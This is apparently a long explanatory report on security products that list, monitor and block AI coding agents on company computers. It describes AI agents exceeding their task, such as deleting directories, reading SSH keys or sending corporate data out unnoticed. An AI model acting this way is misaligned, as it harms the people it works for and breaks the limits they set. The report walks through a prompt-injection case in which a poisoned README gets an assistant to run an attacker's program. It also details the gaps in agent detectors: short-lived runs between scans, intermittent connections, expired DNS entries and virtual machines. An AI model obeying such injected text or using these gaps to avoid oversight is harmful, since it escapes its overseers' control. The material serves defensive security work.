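# Endpoint Security Products for AI Agents: How They Monitor and Block Coding Assistants, and Whether Agent Risk Is an Endpoint Problem

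## What a coding assistant does on a computer, and what security software already recorded

Endpoint security products for AI agents are programs that organisations install on laptops, desktops and servers to list the AI agents there, record what they do, and block some of their actions. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. The main example is the coding assistant, which reads and edits code and runs commands. Coding assistants include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. An endpoint is a computer that people or programs work on, as opposed to the network between computers.

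Security companies have sold endpoint products for monitoring and blocking AI agents since late 2025. CrowdStrike, an established maker of endpoint security software, argues that the device is the best place to watch and stop AI actions because they often end up running there, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike targets AI security gap with Falcon platform expansion at RSAC Conference* (2026). Judging that claim requires knowing what a coding assistant does on a computer and how much of it security software was already recording.

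### From a request to a command

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the steps for Codex. A developer types a request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The Codex program on the developer's computer combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder to form a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the developer or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is the shell and the argument is `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command on the local machine, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final message. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain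 hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text, usually on a remote server, and a local program turns some of that text into processes and file changes. Each command therefore has a history in both the conversation, where someone made a request and the model chose how to carry it out, and the operating system, where a process started.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* has a longer example of the same loop. Given the request "fix the failing tests", Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The developer types only the request, and the model generates the commands as it receives each result.

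An agent need not be a commercial product, either. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three properties: it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines can have all three.

### The user's permissions

A coding assistant normally runs under the account of whoever started it. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." When the assistant tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the developer's account has permission to open it and, if so, allows the access.

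In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode in a terminal, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as unsafe. Both checks happen before a command runs and don't limit what it can do once approved. Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

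A sandbox limits a running command because the operating system enforces the restrictions on the command and every process it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* in June 2026, sandboxed commands could by default write only to the project folder but could read almost the whole computer, including `~/.ssh/` and `~/.aws/credentials`, which hold keys for remote servers and Amazon's cloud. The sandbox also asked for approval before a command contacted a new domain, which limited where a command could send a key it had read. The sandbox did not run natively on Windows. If it could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless an administrator had changed that setting.

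### What EDR records

Security teams had software monitoring such machines well before coding assistants arrived. Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, records processes, files and connections on a computer, raises alerts, and can stop a process or cut the machine off from the network. *Are we there yet?* (2023), a study of these tools in industry, divides a typical system into two parts. The first is a program on each monitored computer that collects logs of process, file, registry and network operations (the registry is where Windows keeps its settings). The security literature often calls this program an "agent", but "sensor" avoids confusion with AI agents. The second is a server that receives the logs, searches them for attacks, and helps analysts find out how an attack began.

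The most useful thing in those logs is the process tree. Every process has a parent, the process that started it, and EDR records both. Microsoft, for instance, stores a fingerprint of the initiating process's file alongside a fingerprint of the file involved in the event. An analyst can follow the parents upwards from a suspicious command to find what started it. For a test run inside Claude Code, the tree might have a terminal window at the top, then Claude Code, then a shell, and the test program at the bottom.

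Canale and Soulis point out that some agents' tools, such as those for editing files or making web requests, run inside the agent's own process and start no shell. These actions add no new process to the process tree. Security software records such an edit as a file write by the assistant. It also records network connections, but encryption hides their contents, and model providers often use content delivery networks that also serve unrelated sites.

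EDR tools detect attacks largely by rules. According to *After the Breach* (2024), they compare events with a curated database such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and flag the matches. A classic example is a document editor starting a shell, which is rarely part of legitimate use. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes how the EDR product Carbon Black adds context to its rules, for example by looking up the reputation of the process involved. Even with ordinary malware, an attacker can often evade a rule by changing the attack slightly, which is a known weakness of this approach.

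When an alert is serious enough, the software can act. In Carbon Black, the alert service can instruct the sensor to terminate a known malicious process. Microsoft also lets security staff stop and quarantine a file, restrict which applications may run, or isolate the device. Microsoft describes isolation, the most drastic of these, as blocking all external connections except those to required security services and any exceptions the customer has defined. If a coding assistant's model runs on a remote server, isolation would cut off the assistant as well as the attacker, because the assistant could no longer send prompts to the model. An agent with a model on the same machine could keep working offline.

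All this predates the agent products, and some of what vendors now sell for agents is similar. SiliconANGLE reported that CrowdStrike's runtime protection tracks commands, scripts, file activity and network connections, traces suspicious behaviour to the originating process, and isolates the machine. An EDR customer would have recognised all of these features five years ago, but the attempt to tie the events to a particular AI application would have been new.

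EDR covers one computer at a time, but an attack can involve several systems. Organisations therefore send EDR output to a SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store for security events. The US National Security Agency says SIEM systems "collect, aggregate, and correlate log data" (NSA, 2025). The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes their value as bringing together data that would otherwise be scattered. Suppose a process on a laptop reads a key, and ten minutes later somebody uses that key to log in to a cloud account from an unfamiliar address. The laptop's sensor records the first event, the cloud provider logs the second, and an analyst can connect them in the SIEM.

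### MCP, hooks, gateways and prompt injection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example to query a database or fetch a ticket from an issue tracker. Some servers are remote, and others run on the user's computer with the permissions of the user's account. The assistant starts these local servers as processes, so they show up in the process tree. Their code may come from anyone. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server. Codex's sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which Bolin writes "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails".

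A hook is a point at which a coding assistant runs an outside program that can inspect, change or block a prompt or tool call. Hooks let a security product act before the operating system is involved. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's internal system for monitoring its agents, reports that the company uses hooks to block serious credential leaks.

An AI gateway is a server through which an organisation routes traffic between agents, models and tools in order to log and filter it. Changing the address to which an agent sends its model requests can be enough to route them through a gateway. A user can change the address back just as easily, unless something else on the machine or the network prevents it. Li and colleagues object that a gateway misses some information, such as which packages are on the machine. They built a sensor instead, so they are not neutral, but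 gateways do have this limit because they handle only the traffic routed through them.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. It is possible because the loop puts tool output into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may fail to tell them apart. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a coding assistant with web access and a shell. The user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README telling the AI to download and run a program. The assistant reads the README, the line enters the prompt, and the model's next tool call runs the attacker's program. The attacker did this without access to the user's machine, by editing a text file that the assistant was likely to read.

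### Three different risks

Vendors tend to use "agent risk" as a single label for at least three different risks that their products address. A tool that works well against one may be useless against another.

One is the attacker who steers an agent. The standard example is a poisoned README, but Dehghantanha also includes attackers who publish a malicious plugin or package, or take over a service the agent relies on. The attacker's instruction is the only hostile element, since the user's request is innocent and the company has approved the agent.

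An approved agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. For example, a developer asks for a small repair and the assistant deletes a directory, or opens a credentials file because a script seemed to need it. Malware terms fit this poorly because there is no intruder to remove. This behavior can also be hard to distinguish from an attacker steering the agent. Li and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, after which the agent reads the user's SSH keys and makes a web request. The ticket may have contained an injected instruction, or the model may have taken these steps without one. Both cases look the same on the machine, and a security team would want to stop both, but it needs to look for an attacker only in the first.

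Some agents are unapproved and unlisted, part of what the industry calls shadow AI. Canale and Soulis expect most of these to come from well-meaning employees who install a tool to get work done, often without knowing that a policy exists. Some employees will write their own agents. Agents can also install packages, start MCP servers or schedule scripts that no one reviewed. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. That figure covers AI tools of every kind, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular. An unlisted agent may do nothing harmful, but the organisation still cannot tell who receives its data or apply rules to a program it doesn't know about.

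A security team mainly needs an inventory to deal with the unlisted agent. For the other two, it needs to know whether an action fits what the user asked for, and even a complete inventory doesn't help with that.

### The same events, without the request

Developers and coding assistants both edit files, install packages, run tests, start shells and open encrypted connections all day. Even without an agent, the ordinary command `npm install` downloads code from the internet and runs installation scripts through a shell, which superficially resembles an agent's activity. Canale and Soulis call such a program a "behavioural twin" of the agent when its processes and connections look the same and only the service it talks to differs. A rule strict enough to catch the agent will therefore also interrupt the developer.

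An agent is sometimes easy to identify from the process tree, for example when the program is called Claude Code. But many assistants run inside a code editor or a general-purpose interpreter, in processes that are legitimate, carry a known publisher's signature, and start shells for other reasons. Identifying the agent also doesn't establish whether its action was appropriate. If an assistant reads an SSH key, that may be part of the job when the developer asked it to repair a deployment script that logs in to a server, but something has gone wrong if the developer asked for a summary of a ticket. EDR records the same file, process and account in both cases.

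The request differs, and EDR does not record it. Li and colleagues' main criticism of existing tools is that they capture a file write but not the prompt that led to it or the model's reasoning in between. That missing information is often on the same disk, though. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool use and result in a plain text file in the user's home directory, where a sensor with the right permissions could read it.

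## How the products came to market, from late 2025 to November 2026

The first of these products covered the text passing between people, agents and models, which EDR leaves out. During 2026 the vendors linked that text to the process records they were already collecting and added ways to stop an agent. They often announced features months before customers could use them, so the release labels matter. "Generally available" means any paying customer can use a feature, while "preview" or "early access" means customers can try it but the vendor may still change it substantially.

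### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike made Falcon AI Detection and Response (Falcon AIDR), an addition to its Falcon security platform, generally available in December 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) said that "prompts are the new malware", and most of the product's features worked on text. AIDR logged how employees used AI, blocked prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety rules), and kept credentials and regulated data from reaching a model. The company also promised to "contain malicious agent actions", but its announcement didn't explain how.

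CrowdStrike followed with endpoint features in March 2026 at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show. The technology news site Techzine listed three. EDR AI Runtime Protection applies the usual EDR process tracing and machine isolation to AI applications. Shadow AI Discovery finds AI applications, MCP servers and development tools. AIDR for Endpoint extends prompt inspection to desktop programs such as ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. CrowdStrike had also bought Seraphic Security in January, which let it run similar protection inside web browsers.

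In March, prompt inspection and process tracing were still separate features. CrowdStrike combined them in Falcon Guardian, which it introduced on 1 September as the successor to AIDR. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that, for supported agents, Guardian links prompts, tool calls and MCP servers to the operating system activity that follows. Administrators can also decide which types of agent may run on company machines.

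Several parts of Guardian were not ready. The AI gateway was "pre-beta", with general availability planned for the fourth quarter, and a service in which CrowdStrike analysts watch a customer's agents was due later in September. CrowdStrike ended its blog post by telling customers to base purchases on features that already existed. CrowdStrike (2026) said in its press release that Guardian discovers agents on Windows and macOS, but in the blog post of the same day it also listed Linux.

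The gateway became generally available on schedule. CrowdStrike (2026) announced it on 3 November, together with hooks for six widely used agents and an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates unauthorised agents and stops them from running again. The kill switch was first on a list titled "Available Today", but according to the small print, it works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". It therefore did not yet work on the endpoint, where CrowdStrike had argued all year for control, although Guardian could already keep unapproved types of agent from running.

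The same announcement covered two additions that extend what the sensor can observe. Endpoint network inspection examines AI traffic entering and leaving the computer. Customers can also run the Falcon sensor inside the virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one) used by Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. CrowdStrike presented this as a way to see activity inside the virtual machine.

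CrowdStrike also plans to buy Fiddler AI, whose software monitors how agents behave. The purchase would let customers evaluate agents before deployment and help explain why an agent acted as it did. CrowdStrike has not completed the deal and has warned investors that it may not bring the expected benefits.

CrowdStrike changed its position on where to control agents as its product grew. In September it called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". Nine weeks later its president, Michael Sentonas, said, "One control point isn't enough". By then the company was also selling a gateway and hooks.

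### SentinelOne

SentinelOne, another maker of EDR software, took a similar route. It released a portfolio called Prompt Security in November 2025 and added Prompt AI Agent Security at the RSA Conference in March 2026. SentinelOne (2026) described the addition as a central point for discovering agents and setting policy on the MCP servers they use. A function that corrects an agent's behaviour before it takes an unauthorised action was in preview. In one of SentinelOne's examples, OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people run on their own machines, sends corporate data to an outside address without the user's knowledge.

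SentinelOne's Singularity Agentic Detection and Response (Singularity ADR), which is unrelated to Uber's ADR, came in October. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*, it inventories agents and MCP servers, records the user's request together with the processes that followed, and blocks prompt injection and credential theft. SentinelOne also claims it can stop one agent mid-action while the rest of a workflow continues, a narrower response than isolating the machine.

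SentinelOne opened the product only to early access, on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026). The launch material nevertheless described all this in the present tense, as though it were available to any customer.

### Microsoft

On 1 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of Agent 365, its service for managing AI agents. It also said its security and device-management software would start finding local agents on Windows, beginning with OpenClaw. Customers in an early-access programme could see which machines had OpenClaw and block the "common ways" of running it.

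A month later, Microsoft added agent features to Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) announced a preview that could discover more than 20 types of local agent, including those of Microsoft's competitors. It could block malicious activity in only two, Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, and support for OpenClaw and Codex was "coming soon".

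Microsoft again contradicted itself about which operating systems were supported. Shteinberg wrote that discovery worked on Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's technical documentation from the same month and its list of new features mentioned only Windows. The documentation is probably more reliable, because administrators use it to set the product up.

The preview had other limits. Miller (2026) reported in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that users would need a Plan 2 licence for Defender. Appel found in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that blocking worked only on devices set to receive beta updates, and advised readers to try it on a couple of test machines.

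By 19 October, Microsoft could discover 60 types of local agent, 35 of them newly added, according to JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026). Discovery was generally available by the company's Ignite conference on 17 November. Microsoft also announced in *Ignite 2026* (2026) that it was extending runtime protection for local agents on Windows.

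### Palo Alto Networks and Cisco

Palo Alto Networks announced on 17 February 2026 that it would acquire Koi, a company that secures AI agents and the tools they connect to, as Constellation Insights' *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi, adds AI agent endpoint security* (2026) reported. It had completed the acquisition by mid-April, according to StorageNewsletter's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Koi to Secure the Agentic Endpoint* (2026).

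Palo Alto Networks planned to attach Koi to two existing products. Its *Securing the Agentic Endpoint* (2026) said that Koi would extend Prisma AIRS, the company's AI security platform, to agents on the endpoint. The company also planned a new module for Cortex XDR, its endpoint detection product, to find and fix risks in AI software. By the end of June, it was promoting Cortex XDR and Koi together in *How Cortex XDR and Koi Agentic Endpoint Security Can Protect* (2026).

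Palo Alto Networks also continued to sell Koi as a standalone product. It said customers could run Koi "alongside their existing EDR solutions", so the company can sell it to organisations that use a competitor's EDR and do not want to replace it.

Cisco approached agents from the network. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, a comparison from September 2026, describes Cisco's AI Defense as part of the company's networking and security products. AI Defense checks models and applies rules while they run but, in the analyst's view, shows less than Guardian about what an agent does on a laptop. That makes it more a related product than a direct equivalent of the endpoint products.

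### What customers could use by mid-November 2026

The table combines the vendors' announcements with Microsoft's June documentation. For Guardian, "agents supported" includes only agents with hooks, because CrowdStrike also claims to discover previously unknown agents.

| Vendor | Product | Date | Operating systems | Agents supported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Falcon AIDR | December 2025 | – | Employees' AI tools and customers' own AI systems | Generally available; now part of Guardian |
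| CrowdStrike | EDR AI Runtime Protection, Shadow AI Discovery, AIDR for Endpoint | March 2026 | – | For prompt inspection: desktop programs including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor | Announced in March; AIDR functions now part of Guardian |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon Guardian | September 2026 | Windows and macOS; Linux in the blog post only | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenCode, Cursor | Generally available |
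| CrowdStrike | Guardian's AI gateway | November 2026 | – | Agents whose traffic passes through it | Generally available |
| CrowdStrike | Guardian's AI Kill Switch | November 2026 | – | Unauthorised agents | Available at the gateway; only announced for the endpoint |
| CrowdStrike | Guardian's endpoint network inspection | November 2026 | Windows, macOS | Agents that send AI traffic over the network | Generally available on Windows; early access on macOS |
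| SentinelOne | Prompt AI Agent Security | March 2026 | – | Agents that use MCP servers | Automatic correction in preview in March |
| SentinelOne | Singularity ADR | October 2026 | – | Local agents, plus agents on Salesforce, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic platforms | Early access |
| Microsoft | Defender: discovery of local agents | June 2026 | Windows; macOS in the launch post only | 60 types, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot | Generally available |
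| Microsoft | Defender: runtime protection | June 2026 | Windows | Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in June | Preview in June; extended in November |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi Agentic Endpoint Security | April 2026 (purchase completed) | – | – | On sale separately and with Cortex XDR |

### Why the vendors moved from prompts to actions

A prompt filter can only catch hostile text, so it may miss an approved agent that exceeds its task. The vendors give reasons along these lines for adding control over actions, though each stresses a different risk.

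In September, CrowdStrike argued that other tools could find AI software or inspect single exchanges but could not connect either to what happened next on the machine. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, added, "Governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion." In December 2025 Sentonas had talked about adversaries hiding instructions in the material that AI tools read, but by November he was describing agents that meet an obstacle and take steps nobody authorised.

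In October, SentinelOne's chief product officer, Chris Corde, went further, calling unintended behaviour by approved agents "an equal if not more prominent risk" than attackers. The company referred to recent high-profile events but named none, and it gave no count of either kind of incident. The claim may be right, but readers can't check it from the launch announcement.

In Help Net Security's *Palo Alto Networks intends to acquire Koi, advancing agentic endpoint security*, Palo Alto Networks argued that extensions, plugins, packages and scripts increasingly determine what a computer does, and that organisations have little central oversight of them. This argument is mainly about what people and agents install, which calls for a different kind of product from one that monitors an agent at work.

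Microsoft did not make the same move from text to actions. Shteinberg's main worry was a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or repository, and Defender's runtime protection looks for such instructions in prompts, tool calls and tool results. Microsoft describes each scan as a quick check at one of those points "rather than continuous monitoring of the agent process". In March, CrowdStrike used nearly the same name for tracing processes and isolating machines. Buyers therefore have to ask what each product labelled "runtime protection" inspects and what it can stop.

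### Selling a second use for the same sensor

CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft already had sensors on their customers' computers, so they can sell those customers an agent product without another installation. NAND Research considers this a real convenience for Falcon customers, since Guardian needs no new sensor, but warns that they will depend on one supplier for more and more of their security.

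In September, CrowdStrike claimed "more endpoint real estate than anyone" and said that this advantage "now defines AI agent security". SentinelOne stressed that Singularity ADR runs on the platform its existing customers use, and said it had more than 15,000 customers and partners. Microsoft required a licence for its own EDR product to use its features.

CrowdStrike can sell customers its SIEM as well as its sensor. It says that agents generate "orders of magnitude more telemetry" than people or traditional applications, and that sending all of it to another company's SIEM could become very expensive. It offers to put the data in its own SIEM without a separate ingestion charge. Customers may well save money this way, but they would also have another reason to stay with CrowdStrike.

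A company with sensors on millions of laptops would have reason to make the case for the endpoint whether or not it was the best one, though the case may still be right. The same caution applies to a company that starts from the network or from user accounts. Microsoft, which also sells an identity system, announced temporary permissions for agents in October alongside the longer discovery list, JC reported.

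In March CrowdStrike said that its sensors had detected more than 1,800 different AI applications, with nearly 160 million installations across its customers. This is evidence that AI software is common on company machines, but it is poor evidence about agents, because an "AI application" can be a simple chat program that never runs a command. CrowdStrike also said in September that Falcon was on "hundreds of millions of devices". If both figures are right, the sensors detected less than one AI application per device on average.

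Other large numbers measure something broader than agents on endpoints. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in its management service, Agent 365, since May. That figure doesn't show how many of them run on laptops. SentinelOne cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would grow by 73.9% a year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly sixteenfold. Gartner's category includes the use of AI to improve ordinary security as well as the protection of AI, so agent products account for only part of it.

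Claims to be first or leading are even less informative. CrowdStrike called AIDR "the industry's first unified platform" for securing every layer of a company's AI, and SentinelOne calls itself "the AI Security leader". The vendors also name their own categories, which makes it easy to be first in them. CrowdStrike has AI Detection and Response, SentinelOne has Agentic Detection and Response, and Palo Alto Networks has Agentic Endpoint Security.

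Analysts' comparisons went out of date quickly, and some were doubtful when they appeared. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike RSA 2026 Announcements* placed SentinelOne among "second-tier" vendors with the widest gap in agent security. In September the firm wrote that SentinelOne had announced no agent product as broad as Guardian, but SentinelOne's Singularity ADR removed that distinction within weeks. In the same September comparison, the firm faulted Palo Alto Networks for lacking a native endpoint sensor. That may be true of Prisma AIRS, but the company also sold Cortex XDR and had owned Koi since April.

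NAND Research also judged Microsoft's products to be of limited use with other companies' agents, although Defender's preview had covered Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini's command-line tool since June. The firm discloses that it does business with many technology companies, possibly including those it reviews. By mid-November, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne differed most clearly in timing. Customers had been able to buy CrowdStrike's Guardian since September, while SentinelOne launched Singularity ADR in early access in late October.

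## Finding out which agents are on a machine

All these products start by listing the agents on a machine. A commercial program such as Claude Code is easy to find, but a script that an employee wrote last week is hard to find. Canale and Soulis cover both cases in detail. They also built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for AI agents on Windows machines. They tested it themselves, but others can check the results because the code and test scripts are public.

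### What agents leave behind

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence of an agent into six layers:

- Software identity: the program's name, location and publisher's signature.
- Running processes: command lines, parents and children.
- Network: open connections and the services at the other end.
- Installation: records of installed programs, editor extensions and packages.
- Configuration: settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and variables that tell a program where to send its model requests.
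- History: traces that Windows keeps of programs that ran earlier, and the dates on an agent's own history folders.

The process and network layers show what is happening now, while the other four mostly show what someone installed or used before. Canale and Soulis also sort the software into nine classes, which are easiest to find in different layers.

| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
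| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All layers except installation, which is secondary |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All layers except processes, which are secondary |
| AI-native code editors | Cursor, Windsurf | All layers except processes, which are secondary |
| Agents inside a code editor | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Local model runtimes | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers |
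| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Processes, network |
| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, self-hosted gateways | Processes, configuration |

The classes overlap. Claude Code can run inside a code editor and start MCP servers, so one developer's setup may belong to three classes. Some of the software isn't an agent. Ollama, for example, runs a language model on the user's machine, but the model can't act on the machine until another program gives it tools. A count of "AI agents found" therefore depends heavily on what the product counts.

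Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code with a short Python script on the same workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. Its process ran from a recognisable folder, was connected to Anthropic's servers and had started two kinds of shell. The machine also had a Claude Code editor extension, an installed package, configuration folders and a recently changed history folder. Most of this evidence would remain after the developer closed the program.

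The only evidence of the script was a shell and a connection to Anthropic, and both would disappear once it stopped. Its process was called `python.exe`, like that of every other Python script on the machine. An inventory of installed software would list Python but not the script.

The connection is useful evidence only if a security product can work out which service it leads to. Windows records which process owns each connection but identifies the other end only by its IP address. To find the service's name, Agent Detector checks Windows' cache of recent name lookups, which may show that the address belonged to a service such as OpenAI's API a minute ago. It also has a list of address ranges that a provider uses only for its model service, such as the ranges Anthropic publishes. The address ranges are better evidence because they don't expire and, unlike addresses on a content delivery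 network, don't serve unrelated sites.

Agent Detector then combines the layers. It reports a "probable agent" if a process appears to be connected to a model and has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren. This rule can catch a script that has no product name. Agent Detector recognises model services mainly from its catalogue, which listed 184 service entries and 39 tools in the tested version. It can also infer a connection to a model from a setting that sends model requests to an unlisted address, or from a port that local models commonly use.

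### The behavioural-twin argument

EDR products have long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, and they could look for unknown agents the same way. For example, a rule might flag any interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted connection open and has started a shell. Canale and Soulis argue formally that such a rule can't distinguish an agent from another kind of program that behaves the same way.

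The paper describes what an observer can see of a running program p as a pair, x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)). Identity, ι, is text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, package, website or address range. Behaviour, β, is everything else, including the shape of the process tree and the number, timing and volume of connections. Generic names such as `python.exe` count as behaviour because they don't identify a product.

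Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that depends only on β gets the same input for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, f must either miss a or wrongly flag b, however it is tuned.

The test scripts include an exact pair, labelled A02 and B01. Both run the same Python script, which contacts a web service every five seconds and runs a harmless shell command each time. A02 contacts Anthropic's API and B01 contacts PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They have the same β, a Python process that opens an encrypted connection and starts a command shell, and differ only in ι. The two behavioural rules that Canale and Soulis tried flagged both programs. Agent Detector flagged only A02, because it recognised Anthropic's address range.

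Identity alone isn't enough either, because a chat program and an agent may connect to the same model service, and the connection doesn't show whether the program can run commands. Canale and Soulis therefore use identity to establish that a program uses a model and behaviour to establish that it acts on the machine.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to programs whose behaviour is identical. A real agent receives its model's reply in a stream of small pieces and often runs its next command just after the reply ends. An ordinary script that downloads package information is unlikely to show that pattern. These timing features belong to β, so a richer behavioural detector could use them to separate many real agents from ordinary automation. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and leave the test to future work.

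The experiment couldn't have tested whether the timing of real agents gives them away. Its scripts used invalid keys, so the model services returned an error instead of a reply, and A02 sent the same command regardless. A02 can still be used to test rules about connections and shells, because it imitates the traces an agent leaves.

### Testing four detectors

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine benign workloads on one Windows 11 laptop. The agents used several model services and three programming languages. The AI components were software that isn't an agent by itself, such as an MCP server running alone. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks such as installing a package or building a program, and one script designed to trigger a false alarm in Agent Detector.

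Each program ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period began. Canale and Soulis compared four detectors:

- The signature rule flags a process whose file name matches a known AI tool.
- The interpreter rule flags an interpreter or similar runtime that has a connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and a shell among its children or grandchildren.
- The any-process rule drops the requirement that the process be an interpreter.
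- Agent Detector combines the identity of the service with the other layers.

They repeated everything five times with ordinary user rights. The table lists a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of those runs.

| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
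| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The signature rule scored zero on the synthetic agents because none of them had a product name. It did find the real AI tools on the same laptop, so the score applies only to home-made agents.

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Outside the prepared tests, the any-process rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer on the same laptop. Every Windows laptop runs Explorer, so a company that used this rule to interrupt people would interrupt many of them for no reason.

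Agent Detector's perfect score includes some weak detections. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. For ten of the 12, it reported a "probable agent", which requires both a model service and a shell. For the other two, the browser-controlling agent and an agent that worked intermittently, it reported only that a process had connected to a model service, as it did for a script with no tools. Canale and Soulis say that counting this result as the detection of an agent is generous to their program.

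Canale and Soulis also changed Agent Detector twice after seeing its mistakes on these tests. An early version flagged the script designed to provoke a false alarm. The next version missed all four agents whose model providers used shared content delivery networks, because it looked up their names in the Windows cache incorrectly. They fixed both faults and reran the tests. The final results for those five programs, out of 21 agents and benign workloads, show that the fixes worked, but not how Agent Detector would do on new cases.

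Canale and Soulis warn that the test is too small to rank the detectors. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and from 52% to 98% for the any-process rule. The false alarm rate also depends on how many twins they included. With 30 ordinary programs and one twin, the behavioural rules might have looked quite good. The experiment is more useful for showing what kinds of mistake each detector makes.

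Five more runs with administrator rights gave nearly the same results, except that Agent Detector missed the intermittent agent every time and found 11 of the 12 agents.

The program did at least run quickly and use little memory. A scan took a median of 154 milliseconds and used about 22 megabytes. One scan an hour would take less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

### What a scan can miss

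Agent Detector is meant to run once an hour, so an agent that runs only briefly can start and finish between scans. In one test, an agent ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and no detector found it. Reading Windows' own records, which requires administrator rights, would show that Python had run, but not what the script did.

Agents that pause between requests are also hard to detect. Canale and Soulis ran one for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. It had a connection open at 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it at 15. The chance of finding such an agent is therefore close to the share of time it is connected. Nobody has measured that share for agents doing real work.

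An agent that keeps a permanent connection open can also go undetected if its provider uses a shared network. The name lookup happens only once, when the connection opens, and the cached entry soon expires. Canale and Soulis kept 12 such connections open for six minutes, and Agent Detector could not identify any of them after the first five minutes. An hourly scan would usually run after the entry had expired.

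Continuous monitoring would remove much of this problem. An EDR sensor can record each name lookup with the process that made it and keep the record after the cache entry expires. Canale and Soulis suggest this but did not test it, so their figures for missed agents shouldn't be applied to CrowdStrike or Microsoft products whose sensors run continuously.

Continuous monitoring leaves other gaps. A rule that relies on identity can't match the agent if its model service is missing from the catalogue and no setting on the machine points to it. The processes and connections of an agent inside a virtual machine don't appear in the host computer's tables. CrowdStrike addresses this for one application, with an option to run its sensor inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Canale and Soulis don't address employees who deliberately hide an agent, since someone with administrator rights can turn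 the scan off.

The catalogue also goes out of date. During their work, Canale and Soulis found that it lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges, and that a folder they had used as a sign of GitHub Copilot's command-line program now also belonged to Copilot in VS Code. The catalogue had no entry for OpenClaw, an agent that Microsoft's products had been detecting for months.

### What commercial products list

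Microsoft Defender checks a machine for agents that are on its list of supported products. In Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, when the feature was in preview, the list included command-line tools, desktop programs, code editors and their extensions, OpenClaw and similar agents, and Ollama Desktop, which fits Canale and Soulis's class of local model runtimes.

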